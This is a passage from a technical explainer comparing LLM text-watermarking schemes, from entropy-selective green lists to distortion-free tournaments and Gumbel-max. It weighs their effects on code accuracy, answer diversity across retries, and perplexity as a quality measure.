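In the same tests, a distortion-free watermark preserved code quality at a temperature of 0.2 but was rarely detected. StarCoder passed 33.6% of the HumanEval problems with it, about the same as without, and the detector caught only 8.5% of the programs. At a temperature of 1, the detector caught 42.7%, but StarCoder's own pass rate fell to 18.3%.

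Zhang and colleagues found the eight-point gap on HumanEval between marking every token and marking selectively. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder and kept γ at 0.5 and δ at 2 for every scheme, which makes the effect of each design easier to see. Their own scheme, CATMark, sets its threshold automatically.

| Scheme | HumanEval: correct | HumanEval: caught | MBPP: correct | MBPP: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
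| Plain green list | 74.4% | 21.3% | 50.5% | 10.4% |
| EWD | 74.6% | 81.7% | 50.5% | 64.4% |
| SWEET, τ = 0.6 | 81.1% | 67.7% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| SWEET, τ = 1.2 | 82.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% | 33.4% |
| CATMark | 82.3% | 82.9% | 51.6% | 67.2% |

EWD matches the plain scheme's pass rates, as expected, and its detection rates are four to six times as high. On HumanEval, SWEET with a threshold of 0.6 recovers about seven of the eight points. Doubling the threshold to 1.2 raises the pass rate by another 1.2 points, or about two of HumanEval's 164 problems, but reduces detections by a third.

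The table has no row for unmarked text, but one of Zhang and colleagues' failed variants gives a rough substitute. It marked so few tokens that its detector did no better than guessing, and its programs passed 81.4% of HumanEval and 51.8% of MBPP. If those rates are close to the unmarked ones, the plain scheme lowered the pass rate by about seven percentage points on HumanEval and little more than one on MBPP. In that case, selective marking avoided nearly all of the loss on HumanEval, but there was little loss to avoid on MBPP.

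### Redrawing and rescaling

An entropy threshold switches the boost on or off. Other methods make the intervention itself gentler. In STA-1, a scheme by Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models*, there is no boost at all. The software draws a token from the model's own distribution and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the software draws once more from the same distribution and keeps whatever comes out. The probability of a green token rises from g to

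g′ = 1 − (1 − g)².

With γ = 0.5, STA-1 makes 75% of tokens green at a flat position, against 88% for the boost with δ = 2. If the most likely token has a probability of 98% and is red, STA-1 raises the chance of a different token from 2% to 3%, while the boost would raise it to 7.9%. If the most likely token is green, STA-1 lowers that chance to 1%. The average over keys stays at 2%, so STA-1 is distortion-free for each single token.

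STA-1 leaves a weak mark in code, so Mao and colleagues added a stronger version, STA-M. Where the entropy is above a threshold, the software may redraw a red token up to M times, and elsewhere it follows STA-1. The extra redraws make this version biased. On HumanEval, with a 7-billion-parameter model of the Llama 2 family, they measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

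| Scheme | Correct programs | Detection score at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 13.8% | – |
| STA-1 | 14.7% | 0.677 |
| STA-M with 16 redraws | 14.0% | 0.764 |
| Plain green list, δ = 1 | 13.5% | 0.643 |
| Plain green list, δ = 1.5 | 9.8% | 0.770 |
| Plain green list, δ = 2 | 9.8% | 0.775 |

STA-M nearly matches the plain scheme's detection at δ = 2 with no visible loss of correct programs, while the plain scheme loses almost a third of them. The model solves few of these problems even without a watermark, so the percentages rest on small numbers. STA-1 presumably scores above the unmarked model by chance, because a distortion-free scheme cannot improve the code.

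MorphMark, a green-list variant from 2025, scales the boost by g, the total probability of the green tokens before the boost. The boost therefore nearly disappears when a strong favourite is red, where it would do harm, and stays strong when the favourite is green, where it does no damage. The software can compute g from the scores it already has, and the detector can still use the plain count of green tokens. However, the detector still counts all the predictable tokens, which now carry even less signal than before.

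### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A single entropy threshold suits some text better than others. Zhang and colleagues built CATMark for output that mixes code with comments or explanation, where the typical entropy changes from line to line. CATMark compares each next-token distribution with the average distribution of each category it has seen so far in the text. It assigns the token to the closest category, or opens a new one if none is close enough. Each category's threshold is the e^(−μ) quantile of the entropies already recorded in it, where μ is their mean.

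In a category of predictable code with a mean entropy of 0.1 nats, the software skips roughly the most predictable 90% of tokens and marks the rest. In a category of free prose with a mean of 1.5 nats, it skips only about 22%. It also marks the first few tokens of each category whatever their entropy, since there is no history yet. The detector can't reconstruct the categories, so it computes one threshold for the whole text and weights the tokens above it by entropy, as in EWD. As a result, it counts some tokens that the software never marked and misses some that it did. The procedure slows generation by about a tenth compared with the plain scheme.

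*Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to decide which tokens to mark. The network takes in a summary of the recent text's meaning, the entropy at the current position and the share of tokens marked so far. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the software marks the token if that number exceeds a cut-off, which is lower when few tokens have been marked. Training on 10,000 news-like texts rewarded both a high z-score and similarity in meaning to the unmarked text. When OPT-6.7B continued news passages, the marked text had a perplexity of 13.6, compared with 17.9 for SWEET and 20.5 for the plain scheme, and the detector missed none of it at a 2% false-alarm rate.

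The network tends to mark adverbs and adjectives and to leave prepositions, conjunctions, punctuation and symbols unmarked. This fits the hope that a watermark can be placed in descriptive words that are easy to replace. But the training also rewarded marking at high entropy itself, so the pattern partly reflects where the model is uncertain. Similarity measures of the kind used here also barely change when a single noun is wrong.

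A watermark can also use grammar instead of entropy to choose which words to mark. Sparse watermarks mark only the word that follows a chosen part of speech, such as a verb, so the detector needs a grammatical tagger but no language model. The same tradeoff remains, because choosing a rare part of speech leaves few marked words to count, while choosing a common one leads to marking many positions where the next word is predictable.

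### What the detector needs to know

Unlike the plain green-list detector, the detectors for SWEET, EWD, CATMark and *Learning to Watermark* need the entropy at each position, which means running a language model. The main obstacle is that a regulator or newspaper would have to hold a copy of the model, or send every suspect text to the company that owns it. The extra time is a smaller problem, since detection rose from 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per text in Lu and colleagues' tests.

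Even the right model gives the wrong entropies without the prompt, because the first lines of a program are much harder to predict without the task description. Lu and colleagues tested this by replacing the MBPP prompts with a generic instruction to write a solution. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of watermarked texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. With the real prompts, EWD scored 0.83 and the plain count 0.50. With the generic prompt, EWD fell to 0.60, losing about two thirds of its advantage, and SWEET fell from 0.77 to 0.58. A teacher who set the assignment has the prompt, but someone checking a program they found online usually doesn't.

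A smaller model can supply the entropies in place of the original, but how much detection suffers depends on the text. Gu and colleagues ran EWD on StarCoder's programs, using entropies from StarCoder itself (15.5 billion parameters) and from its 3-billion and 1-billion versions. The detector caught 78.0%, 77.8% and 74.5% of watermarked programs on HumanEval, and 67.8%, 60.2% and 56.7% on MBPP. The smaller models come from the same family and were probably trained on much the same code. For prose, Sander and colleagues found that entropy weighting in TextSeal added the equivalent of roughly 4 bits of evidence with a 0.8-billion-parameter proxy and 11 with the 27-billion-parameter original, so the proxy delivered a little over a third of the gain.

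Gu and colleagues' own method replaces the stand-in with a much smaller system. A standard sentence-embedding model converts the text so far into a vector, and a small classifier uses it to predict whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold. Together they have 130 million parameters, under 1% of StarCoder's size, and work across models with different tokenizers. On HumanEval, the detection rate was 78.7% and 29.4% of the programs were correct, compared with 78.9% and 30.1% for SWEET with the full model. On MBPP, detection was again level, at 53.4% against SWEET's 53.6%, but more of SWEET's programs were correct, 32.2% against 30.1%. The classifier had trained on MBPP data, so HumanEval is the fairer test.

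The method also searches for a suitable threshold for each text, lowering it in steps of 0.3 and tracking how the share of marked tokens and the number of green ones change. Because the search uses the green tokens in the text under test, it gives human writing several chances to score high. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold has no effect on false alarms, because z has the same distribution in human text at every threshold, but this is true only of a threshold fixed in advance. Their detection rates already account for the effect of the search, since they set the cut-off from real human-written programs. A cut-off taken from the normal curve would produce more false alarms than intended.

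Entropy weighting can also fail to help when the model is available. In Park and colleagues' tests on English stories from a 1-billion-parameter model, SWEET and EWD both did worse than the plain scheme.

### Leaving the reasoning unmarked

When a reasoning model works through a problem, a single wrong step can spoil everything after it. ReasonMark, the scheme from *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, leaves the working unmarked and marks only the answer. The boost for each green token is

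δ = 1.5 + 3·s,

where s is the cosine similarity between the token's vector and the one distilled from the reasoning. A green token that points in the same direction gets 4.5, an unrelated one gets 1.5, and one that points strongly the opposite way gets a penalty. Detection is the plain count and needs neither the model nor the reasoning.

The experiments compared it with a dozen other schemes. These are results for Qwen3-32B on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, and GSM8K, with detection given as AUROC:

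| Scheme | AIME: correct | AIME: detection | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 70.0% | – | 94.0% | – |
| Plain green list | 69.2% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| SWEET | 66.0% | 99.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| EWD | 69.5% | 99.9% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| MorphMark | 68.7% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
| ReasonMark | 69.9% | 99.95% | 94.0% | 95.9% |

ReasonMark comes closest to the unmarked model's accuracy, but its lead over the plain scheme is small, at 0.6 points on AIME and 1.0 on GSM8K. That is only slightly more than the gap between EWD and the plain scheme, 0.3 and 0.7 points, which should be due to chance because the two generate text in exactly the same way. The plain scheme lowered accuracy by only about one point on each benchmark, which leaves little for any selective method to recover.

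On AIME, contrary to the pattern in code, SWEET scored four points below the unmarked model and three below the plain scheme. The gaps were almost the same on a second model, a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Nothing in SWEET's design explains this, because it applies the same kind of boost as the plain scheme at fewer positions. MorphMark's low detection scores, by contrast, are expected, because it holds back its boost and then counts every token.

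On German-to-English translation, ReasonMark scored 9.9 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, while the unmarked model scored 7.9. A watermark that only avoided damaging the text could at best match the unmarked model, so the boost towards on-topic words apparently changed the translations. Both scores are so low that it is hard to tell whether the translations became better. The ablation experiments remove parts of the vector's construction one at a time. None of them adds a watermark to the reasoning, so they can't show how much of ReasonMark's small advantage comes from leaving the reasoning alone.

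## What does a distortion-free watermark preserve, and what does it change?

Selective schemes limit the damage of the green-list boost by applying it less often. Distortion-free schemes have no boost, and defenders of Claude's watermark argue from this that the software still picks each word with the probability the model gave it. This is true on average across all the keys a company might have chosen, but with the key it did choose, a word's probability at a given point in a text can be very different from the model's.

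### A tournament with eight candidates

Dathathri and colleagues illustrate SynthID-Text's keyed tournament with three layers and eight candidates. For each new token the software goes through these steps:

1. It hashes the secret key together with the last four tokens of the text, which gives a seed.
2. The seed fixes three functions, one per layer. Each function assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. The same seed always produces the same values.
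3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's distribution. A likely token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value under the first function goes through, and a real coin toss settles ties.
5. The four winners pair off under the second function, and the last two meet under the third. The final winner goes into the text.

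Take the weather sentence at temperature 1, with these invented values:

| Token | Model's probability | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Probability after three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 66.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25.9% |
| grey | 24.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70.7% |
| windy | 9.0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.4% |

Suppose the eight candidates are five copies of "overcast", two of "grey" and one of "windy". In the first layer, both copies of "grey" beat "overcast", "windy" also beats "overcast", and the last pair is two copies of "overcast", so one of them advances. In the second layer, one "grey" ties with "overcast" and loses the coin toss, while the other beats "windy". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0. The detector recomputes the three values for "grey" from the key and the text, and averages such values over the whole passage. For unmarked text, the average is 0.5.

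With the 30 layers that Dathathri and colleagues generally use, a literal knockout would need more than a billion candidates per token. The software can get the same result by adjusting the probabilities. One layer turns a token's probability p(x) into

p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G),

where g(x) is the token's value in that layer and G is the total probability of all tokens with a value of 1. After the last layer, the software makes a single random draw. The last column of the table comes from applying this formula three times.

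For this key and these four preceding words, the probability of "grey" rises from 24.5% to 70.7%. The green-list boost at δ = 2 had almost exactly the same effect when "grey" was the only green word. The two schemes differ in their average effect across keys.

### Why each match has two competitors

Goedecke's example, in which a model gives "overcast" an 80% probability and "grey" 20%, shows how one layer preserves those probabilities on average. The key can assign the two words values of 0 or 1 in four equally likely ways. If both words get the same value, they tie and the probability of "overcast" stays at 80%. If only "overcast" gets a 1, it loses only when both draws are "grey", so it wins 96% of the time. If only "grey" gets a 1, "overcast" wins only when both draws are "overcast", which happens 64% of the time. The average of 80, 80, 96 and 64 is 80.

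The gain of 16 points under one key exactly cancels the loss of 16 under another. This works for any starting probability p, because p² and 1 − (1 − p)² always add up to 2p. With three or more competitors in a match, the cancellation fails:

| Competitors per match | "Overcast" when only it has a 1 | "Overcast" when only "grey" has a 1 | Average over keys | Average value of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
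| 2 | 96.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41.0% | 75.2% | 0.65 |

When the more likely word has the 1, it already wins nearly every match, so a third competitor helps it little. When it has the 0, each extra draw is another chance to draw the other word, which then wins. On balance, this moves probability towards less likely words, as the green list does, but it also strengthens the signal. Dathathri and colleagues offer this version, which they call distortionary, for cases where strong detection is worth some loss of quality.

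Adding layers does not change the average probabilities. Each layer multiplies the probabilities from the previous layer by 1 + g(x) − G, which averages exactly 1 over that layer's fresh values.

### One token, one answer, several answers

Researchers have used "distortion-free" for several properties, which Dathathri and colleagues sort from weakest to strongest. The weakest, single-token non-distortion, is the sense used so far. It means that each token keeps the model's own probability on average over seeds. The two-competitor tournament and Gumbel-max both have this property.

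Single-sequence non-distortion applies to a whole answer. For every prompt and every possible answer,

average over keys of P_key(answer | prompt) = P_model(answer | prompt).

In the strongest version, the probability of a run of K answers, averaged over keys, must equal the product of the probabilities the model gives each answer separately. The answers must therefore be as independent of one another as they would be without a watermark.

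All three are averages over keys, but a company may use one key for a long time. Averaged over keys, the heroine who reads her letter then cries 70% of the time and laughs 30% of the time. With one fixed key and 30 layers, almost all stories that reach this choice through the same four tokens go the same way. Under about 70% of keys she nearly always cries after those four tokens, and under the rest she nearly always laughs. Stories written with one key still vary only because they reach the choice through different words, and each set of four preceding tokens has its own values.

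### What a repeated phrase does

A repeated phrase can make a scheme break the single-sequence guarantee while keeping the single-token one. Suppose a model writes a travel diary in which "the weather was cold and" comes up on two days, with "overcast" and "grey" equally likely both times. Without a watermark, the diary would use both words half the time. Gumbel-max computes its keyed numbers from the preceding tokens, which are the same on both days, so it picks the same word twice. Each day's word is still "overcast" under half of all keys, but a diary with one of each can no longer occur.

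If the repeated choice leads back into the same phrase, the text can loop. Sander and colleagues saw this when a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems under each of several schemes. They discarded solutions that were unfinished or wrong, or in which a passage of 100 characters recurred three or more times. They kept 48.0% of the unmarked solutions, 48.2% of those marked with SynthID-Text and 39.8% of those marked with single-key Gumbel-max. The remaining Gumbel-max solutions were also shorter, at about 2,400 tokens against 3,300 to 3,500, because the filter had removed the long, looping ones. Single-key Gumbel-max therefore reduced the number of usable answers by about a sixth, despite its exact single-token guarantee. This lowers the quality of individual answers, and anyone reading a looping solution would notice it.

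Repeated-context masking fixes this. As the software writes an answer, it lists the four-token windows it has already used for watermarking. If the current window is on the list, the software draws the next token from the model's distribution without the watermark. Otherwise it applies the watermark and adds the window to the list. On the second day of the diary, the word after "and" would then be an independent draw. No two watermarked tokens in an answer share the same keyed values, so the single-token guarantee holds at every step and therefore for the whole answer. The text carries no watermark signal at the repeats, but tokens there are often predictable and would have carried little signal anyway.

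Sander and colleagues mostly leave masking off because they consider repeated windows of three or more tokens rare in practice. That assumption is safer for a 400-token answer than for a long chain of reasoning. In a small test with five keys on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, masking narrowed the spread of scores between keys from 2.4 points to 0.7 on one coding benchmark and from 1.6 to 0.6 on a general-knowledge benchmark. The spread hardly changed on three other benchmarks, and five runs are too few to measure it well.

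Masking can also extend the guarantee to K answers if the software checks the windows from the last K answers, including the current one. Dathathri and colleagues mostly set K to 1, so the list starts empty with every answer. They note that stronger guarantees weaken detection and take more computation. If the software kept the list forever, every common four-word phrase would soon lose its mark. In a service with millions of users, the last few answers mostly belong to other people, so protecting one person's retries would require a separate list for each conversation.

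### How alike the answers become

With K at 1, two answers to the same prompt begin from the same window, so the software uses the same keyed values for both. This reduces inter-response diversity, which is how much answers to the same prompt differ. With Gumbel-max and a single key, no randomness is left, so the answer is identical every time. A tournament keeps some randomness in the draw of candidates and the tie-breaks. But each layer tends to push a word's probability towards 0 or 1, so a tournament with many layers leaves little randomness.

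TextSeal, a scheme by Sander and colleagues, adds randomness to Gumbel-max with a second key. At each token, the software picks the second key with probability α and the first key otherwise, then applies the usual Gumbel-max rule with that key. The detector has no record of which key produced a token, so it adds the scores under both keys, weighting the first key's score by 1 − α and the second's by α.

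The following figures give the chance that two answers to the same prompt agree on one word choice and on ten in a row. They cover the simplest case, where each choice is between two equally likely words.

| Scheme | Agree on one choice | Agree on ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 50% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, 3 layers | 65% | 1.4% |
| Tournament, 10 layers | 83% | 15% |
| Tournament, 30 layers | 97% | about 75% |
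| Gumbel-max, two keys, α = 0.5 | 75% | 6% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys, α = 0.1 | 91% | 39% |
| Gumbel-max, one key | 100% | 100% |

Once two answers differ by a word, their windows differ too, and they continue with unrelated values until they share another phrase. The resemblance should therefore be strongest in the opening lines. Consistent with this, the blogger Keyvan (2026) reports a small test in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*. The consultant Natzir Turrado reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times, with the same prompt, for an account of a seaside holiday. Four of the watermarked answers opened in nearly the same way, with a heart that still sings or dances at the memory. Without the watermark, three answers opened differently. The test used only one prompt, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

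The larger comparisons come from the developers. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max both reduce diversity, but that SynthID-Text reduces it less at the same detection rate. They show this in curves and give no numbers in the article's text.

Sander and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores how many of the short word sequences in one answer also occur in another answer from the same model to the same prompt. A higher score means the answers are less diverse. Qwen 3.5-27B answered 1,000 everyday questions in up to 400 tokens each. The researchers varied α from 0 to 0.5 for TextSeal and the number of layers from 2 to 20 for SynthID-Text. TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text at every level of diversity.

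The two results don't contradict each other, since Dathathri and colleagues tested Gumbel-max without a second key. But part of TextSeal's lead probably comes from its detector. Sander and colleagues weighted TextSeal's scores by entropy, which improved detection for every variant of Gumbel-max they tried, often lowering the p-value by several orders of magnitude. They scored SynthID-Text with a z-test that doesn't weight by entropy. They didn't use the trained detector that SynthID-Text's developers used, because it doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate and they couldn't reproduce its published performance.

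### What variety costs the detector

The detector has to rebuild the randomness from the text and the key alone, so any fresh randomness weakens the evidence. For two keys, Sander and colleagues show that the signal, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by a factor of

√(α² + (1 − α)²).

At TextSeal's default α of 0.1 this is 0.91, and a passage needs about 22% more tokens for the same confidence. At α = 0.5 it is 0.71, and the passage must be twice as long.

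Some ways of adding randomness also break the single-token guarantee. For example, the software could drop the watermark and draw again whenever the winning token had a low keyed number R, since such a token adds little signal. But high-probability tokens often win with a low R, so this rule redraws them more often than others. In an example from Sander and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.5 changes probabilities of 90% and 10% to 85.8% and 14.2%. A cut-off of τ^p, where p is the token's probability, removes the bias because the software then redraws every token at the same rate τ.

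In their comparison of such methods, this corrected version did slightly better than two keys where detection was strongest. Mixing the keyed number with a real coin toss did much worse than either. They chose two keys because these suit a common way of speeding up generation, in which a fast draft model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Accepted tokens use one key and replacements use the other, so choosing the key takes no extra time.

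A service could also pick one key at random for each answer. With 100 keys, two answers to the same prompt would share a key only 1% of the time. The detector would have to try all 100 keys, which multiplies the chance of a false alarm by up to 100, so it would need another 6.6 bits of evidence. For Gumbel-max on choices between two equally likely tokens, this lengthens the passage needed for a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate from 72 tokens to about 96. The loss of variety is therefore a design choice that a service can reverse fairly easily for long texts. Very short passages would be the least likely to contain the extra evidence.

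### The dispute over retries

In August 2026 several writers argued that watermarking can't harm Claude's prose because it only replaces one kind of chance with another. Anthropic says its mark "only changes the source of the randomness", and compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. Goedecke imagines friends who, instead of tossing a coin, check the time, count that many words into an encyclopaedia and see whether the word there has an even number of letters. Daniel Jalkut, on Bitsplitting, points out that reversing the digits of every number a random number generator produces leaves the numbers as random as before. Aaronson adds that a reader can't tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones.

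If the software masks repeated windows, each possible answer has the same probability with the watermark as without it, on average over keys. This holds whatever the purpose of the randomness, so for a single answer Gruber is wrong to object that a watermark must make the text at least slightly worse because its randomness, unlike ordinary randomness, isn't there to improve the prose. Examples can't settle whether the companies' claim is true, although Gruber thinks the companies would show some if it were. The claim concerns the odds of all possible answers, so a pair of sample texts would look much the same either way. Anthropic calls its mark a version of SynthID-Text but doesn't say whether it uses masking, how many layers it has or how many keys.

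Keyvan's reply concerns people who enter the same prompt more than once. Anthropic's players start each game from a randomly chosen digit of pi, and Goedecke's friends read the clock before every toss. The watermark's starting point, by contrast, depends only on the key and the last few words, so the same prompt gives the same starting point. Jalkut's reversed numbers stay independent of one another, but the watermark's numbers repeat whenever the last few words do. Aaronson's point that a keyed function passes for random also holds only while each input is new, because the function returns the same output for the same input.

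Keyvan gives three cases where this matters:

- A writer who dislikes a suggested sentence and presses retry is more likely to get something similar.
- A system that generates several answers and keeps the best one has less to choose from.
- A user who asks the same question several times, to see whether the answers agree, can trust the agreement less.

The definitions support all three, because a guarantee for single answers doesn't cover how answers relate to each other. Dathathri and colleagues concede the second case in their supplement, which Keyvan quotes, writing that the loss of diversity could "lower the overall quality of a system which generates many responses". Sander and colleagues list the same limitation for TextSeal and also mention creative brainstorming.

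A watermark can make picking the best of several answers less effective even when the average answer is as good as before. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of being excellent, with or without the watermark. With five independent answers, the chance that at least one is excellent is 83%. If the watermark makes the five so alike that they amount to two independent answers, the chance falls to 51%, and if all five are identical, it is 30%. The same loss affects a person who presses retry and judges the answers themselves.

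Suppose a user asks a model five times when a bridge opened, to check whether the answers agree, and the model gives 1931 a probability of 70% and 1932 a probability of 30%. Without a watermark, all five answers give the same year only about 17% of the time, so the user usually sees that the model is unsure. With single-key Gumbel-max, all five always give the same year, and for 30% of keys that year is 1932. A 30-layer tournament gives nearly the same result. The answers can begin differently and still agree, because the keyed values for the year are the same whenever the words "The bridge opened in" come just before it.

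Keyvan also suspects that the watermark makes answers to different prompts more alike, since all writing shares short phrases. The single-answer guarantee doesn't rule this out. The several-answer guarantee would, because it covers runs of different prompts as well as repeated ones. None of the published tests measured this effect. With a fixed key, the watermark favors the same continuations each time a given four-token phrase appears, but it is unknown how often a reader would meet the same phrase with the same possible continuations.

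Keyvan goes too far in concluding that Gruber was right, because Gruber claimed that the watermark degrades each piece of prose, while Keyvan's evidence concerns sets of answers. Keyvan also presents the admission of reduced diversity as coming from a 56-page supplement, but the main article says that the chosen settings bring "some reduction to inter-response diversity".

Anthropic's claim that watermarking does not affect quality is supported only for single answers. The company says internal testing found no effect on the "level of creativity" of Claude's text, but it doesn't describe the tests, and comparing one answer with another would not have revealed this problem. The Gemini trial it cites has the same gap because users rated responses one at a time.

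Some models have less variety to lose than others. Sander and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has already narrowed the range of answers that modern reasoning models give, which limits the further loss. They leave open how large that loss is across model families.

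## What do perplexity and automatic judges show?

Proofs about watermark quality cover averages over keys, so researchers mostly use software to grade how watermarks affect actual text. They measure how predictable the text is to a second language model (its perplexity), or ask a language model to choose between watermarked and unwatermarked versions.

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

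PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln p_t), summing over the T tokens of the text.

Here p_t is the probability that the scoring model gives to the token at position t, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/5, the perplexity would be 5. The scoring model is usually larger than the one that wrote the text, and researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing. Perplexity also depends on the kind of text, so the useful measure is the gap between marked and unmarked text of the same kind. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) measured a perplexity of 4.92 for unmarked news continuations by the small open model Qwen3-4B and 2.67 for its answers to everyday questions.

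### The first measurements

In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-2.7B to measure the perplexity of text generated by the smaller OPT-1.3B. For each combination of γ and δ, they plotted the average z-score against perplexity. Stronger settings generally raised both, and the best trade-off came from a small green list, with γ = 0.1.

A smaller green list changes the token probabilities more at each position, but it also produces evidence faster. At a flat position with δ = 2, the Kullback-Leibler divergence per token is 0.41 for γ = 0.1 and 0.33 for γ = 0.5. Reaching an average z of 4 takes about 12 tokens with γ = 0.1 and 28 with γ = 0.5, so the total divergence is about 5 for the smaller list and 9 for the larger one. This is consistent with *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), which found that a large δ increases perplexity more when γ is smaller, because that comparison holds δ fixed,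 while the 2023 plot compares settings that give the same z-score.

Using eight-way beam search, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could raise the z-score with almost no increase in perplexity. Beam search looks for probable sequences, and more probable text has lower perplexity, so part of this result follows from the search method itself.

They concluded that the watermark had a "negligible impact on text quality". *WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that later work with automatic judges and practical tasks found noticeable quality losses that the early perplexity tests had not shown.

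### Which scheme gives the most signal for its perplexity?

Later studies compare watermarking schemes by plotting quality against detection for many settings of each scheme. The frontier consists of the settings that no other setting beats on both quality and detection. Three recent comparisons place Gumbel-max very differently, mainly because they measure different things.

The first, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite 100 passages from Charles Dickens, of about 200 tokens each. Mistral-7B scored the rewrites by cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) with the original passage as context, so a rewrite that strayed from Dickens's meaning should have scored worse. Gumbel-max had the best trade-off between quality and watermark strength, followed by MorphMark and SynthID-Text. Gumbel-max has no strength setting, so its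 signal can be strengthened only by raising the temperature or top-p, and any quality lost in doing so comes from looser sampling. Beam search improved the other schemes considerably, but it can't be combined with Gumbel-max because the key already fixes the choice of token.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, treat watermarking as the problem of picking tokens with the highest possible keyed scores, subject to a limit on distortion. Different limits lead to different schemes. Limiting the divergence under each key gives the green list. Requiring the token probabilities, averaged over keys, to match the model's exactly gives Gumbel-max if the keyed scores follow a particular distribution.

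They then used perplexity itself as the limit, which leads to a new rule. The software picks the token with the highest value of

g + λ ln p,

where g is the token's keyed score, p is its probability, and λ is set so that the average of ln p over the chosen tokens stays where the model would have put it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,000 everyday questions in 200 tokens each, and Qwen3-30B scored the answers. Among schemes that left perplexity unchanged, the new rule was the easiest to detect at a 1% false-alarm rate, followed by Gumbel-max and then SynthID-Text.

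A watermark can change the model's word probabilities a lot without changing perplexity. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A watermark that used the first word 78.4% of the time, the third 21.6% of the time and the second never would have the same average surprise, and so the same perplexity. The third word would still appear more than twice as often as it should.

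The new rule also makes answers more alike. Gloaguen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and compared schemes at settings that caught 95% of marked texts. The schemes with the best perplexity, theirs and Gumbel-max, had the least varied answers. The researchers also prove that an optimal scheme constrained only on average over keys must always give the same answer to the same prompt.

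The third comparison comes from Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*. Their scheme, LUNA, is a distortion-free tournament that uses 5, 15 or 30 layers depending on how freely the grammar lets the next word vary, the same signal that STELA uses. They tested it on encyclopaedia and news text in six languages, with a small model for each language, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored everything. Their quality measure is the size of the change in median perplexity, whether up or down. These are averages over the 12 combinations of language and text type:

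| Scheme | Detection (AUROC) | Change in median perplexity | Change in repetition (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 99.82% | 1.29 | 0.006 |
| EWD | 99.90% | 1.12 | 0.006 |
| SWEET | 99.85% | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| MorphMark | 99.02% | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| Gumbel-max | 98.76% | 1.31 | 0.071 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.72% | 0.46 | 0.004 |
| LUNA | 99.59% | 0.05 | 0.002 |

EWD, SWEET, SynthID-Text and LUNA form the frontier here, and Gumbel-max comes last in every column. Its change in perplexity is as large as the green list's, which looks odd for a distortion-free scheme. The likely cause is repetition, which Gumbel-max changed more than ten times as much as any other scheme in the table. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so Gumbel-max probably lowered perplexity while the green list raised it, and the measure counts only the size of the change.

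LUNA's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Park and colleagues chose the best grammar window for each combination after seeing the results, and with one fixed window the change in perplexity was 0.10 to 0.14. Differences this small may also be noise. EWD generates text exactly as the plain green list does, yet their perplexities differ by 0.17. Unless the two ran with different settings, that gap is due to chance, and it is larger than LUNA's change with a fixed window.

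### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity averages over the whole text, so one wrong word hardly affects it, even if that word is a drug dose or the name of the person a court convicted. Suppose a 200-token answer contains one wrong token with a probability of 0.001, and the right token had a probability of 0.9. The total negative log-probability rises by ln(0.9/0.001) = 6.8, or 0.034 per token. Perplexity therefore rises by a factor of e^0.034, or about 3.5%, which would move an answer from 4.92 to 5.09.

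A mistake raises perplexity even less where the model was unsure. If the model gives a 70% chance to 1931, the year the bridge opened, and a 30% chance to 1932, writing 1932 raises the perplexity of a 200-token answer by 0.4%. Most of the swaps that the green-list boost causes happen where the model is unsure.

A large rise in perplexity is also hard to interpret. With the stronger of two green-list settings, Zhao and colleagues found that perplexity rose from 4.92 to 6.65 on 200-token texts, which is about 60 units of extra surprise per text. Nine errors like the one above would produce that rise, but so would 87 harmless swaps to a word half as probable. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a study of medical text, found that the size of the rise poorly predicted the loss of accuracy. One model kept its accuracy despite a clear rise, while another lost 31 points after a moderate one.

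 One model in its tests kept its accuracy despite a clear rise, and another lost 31 points after a moderate one.

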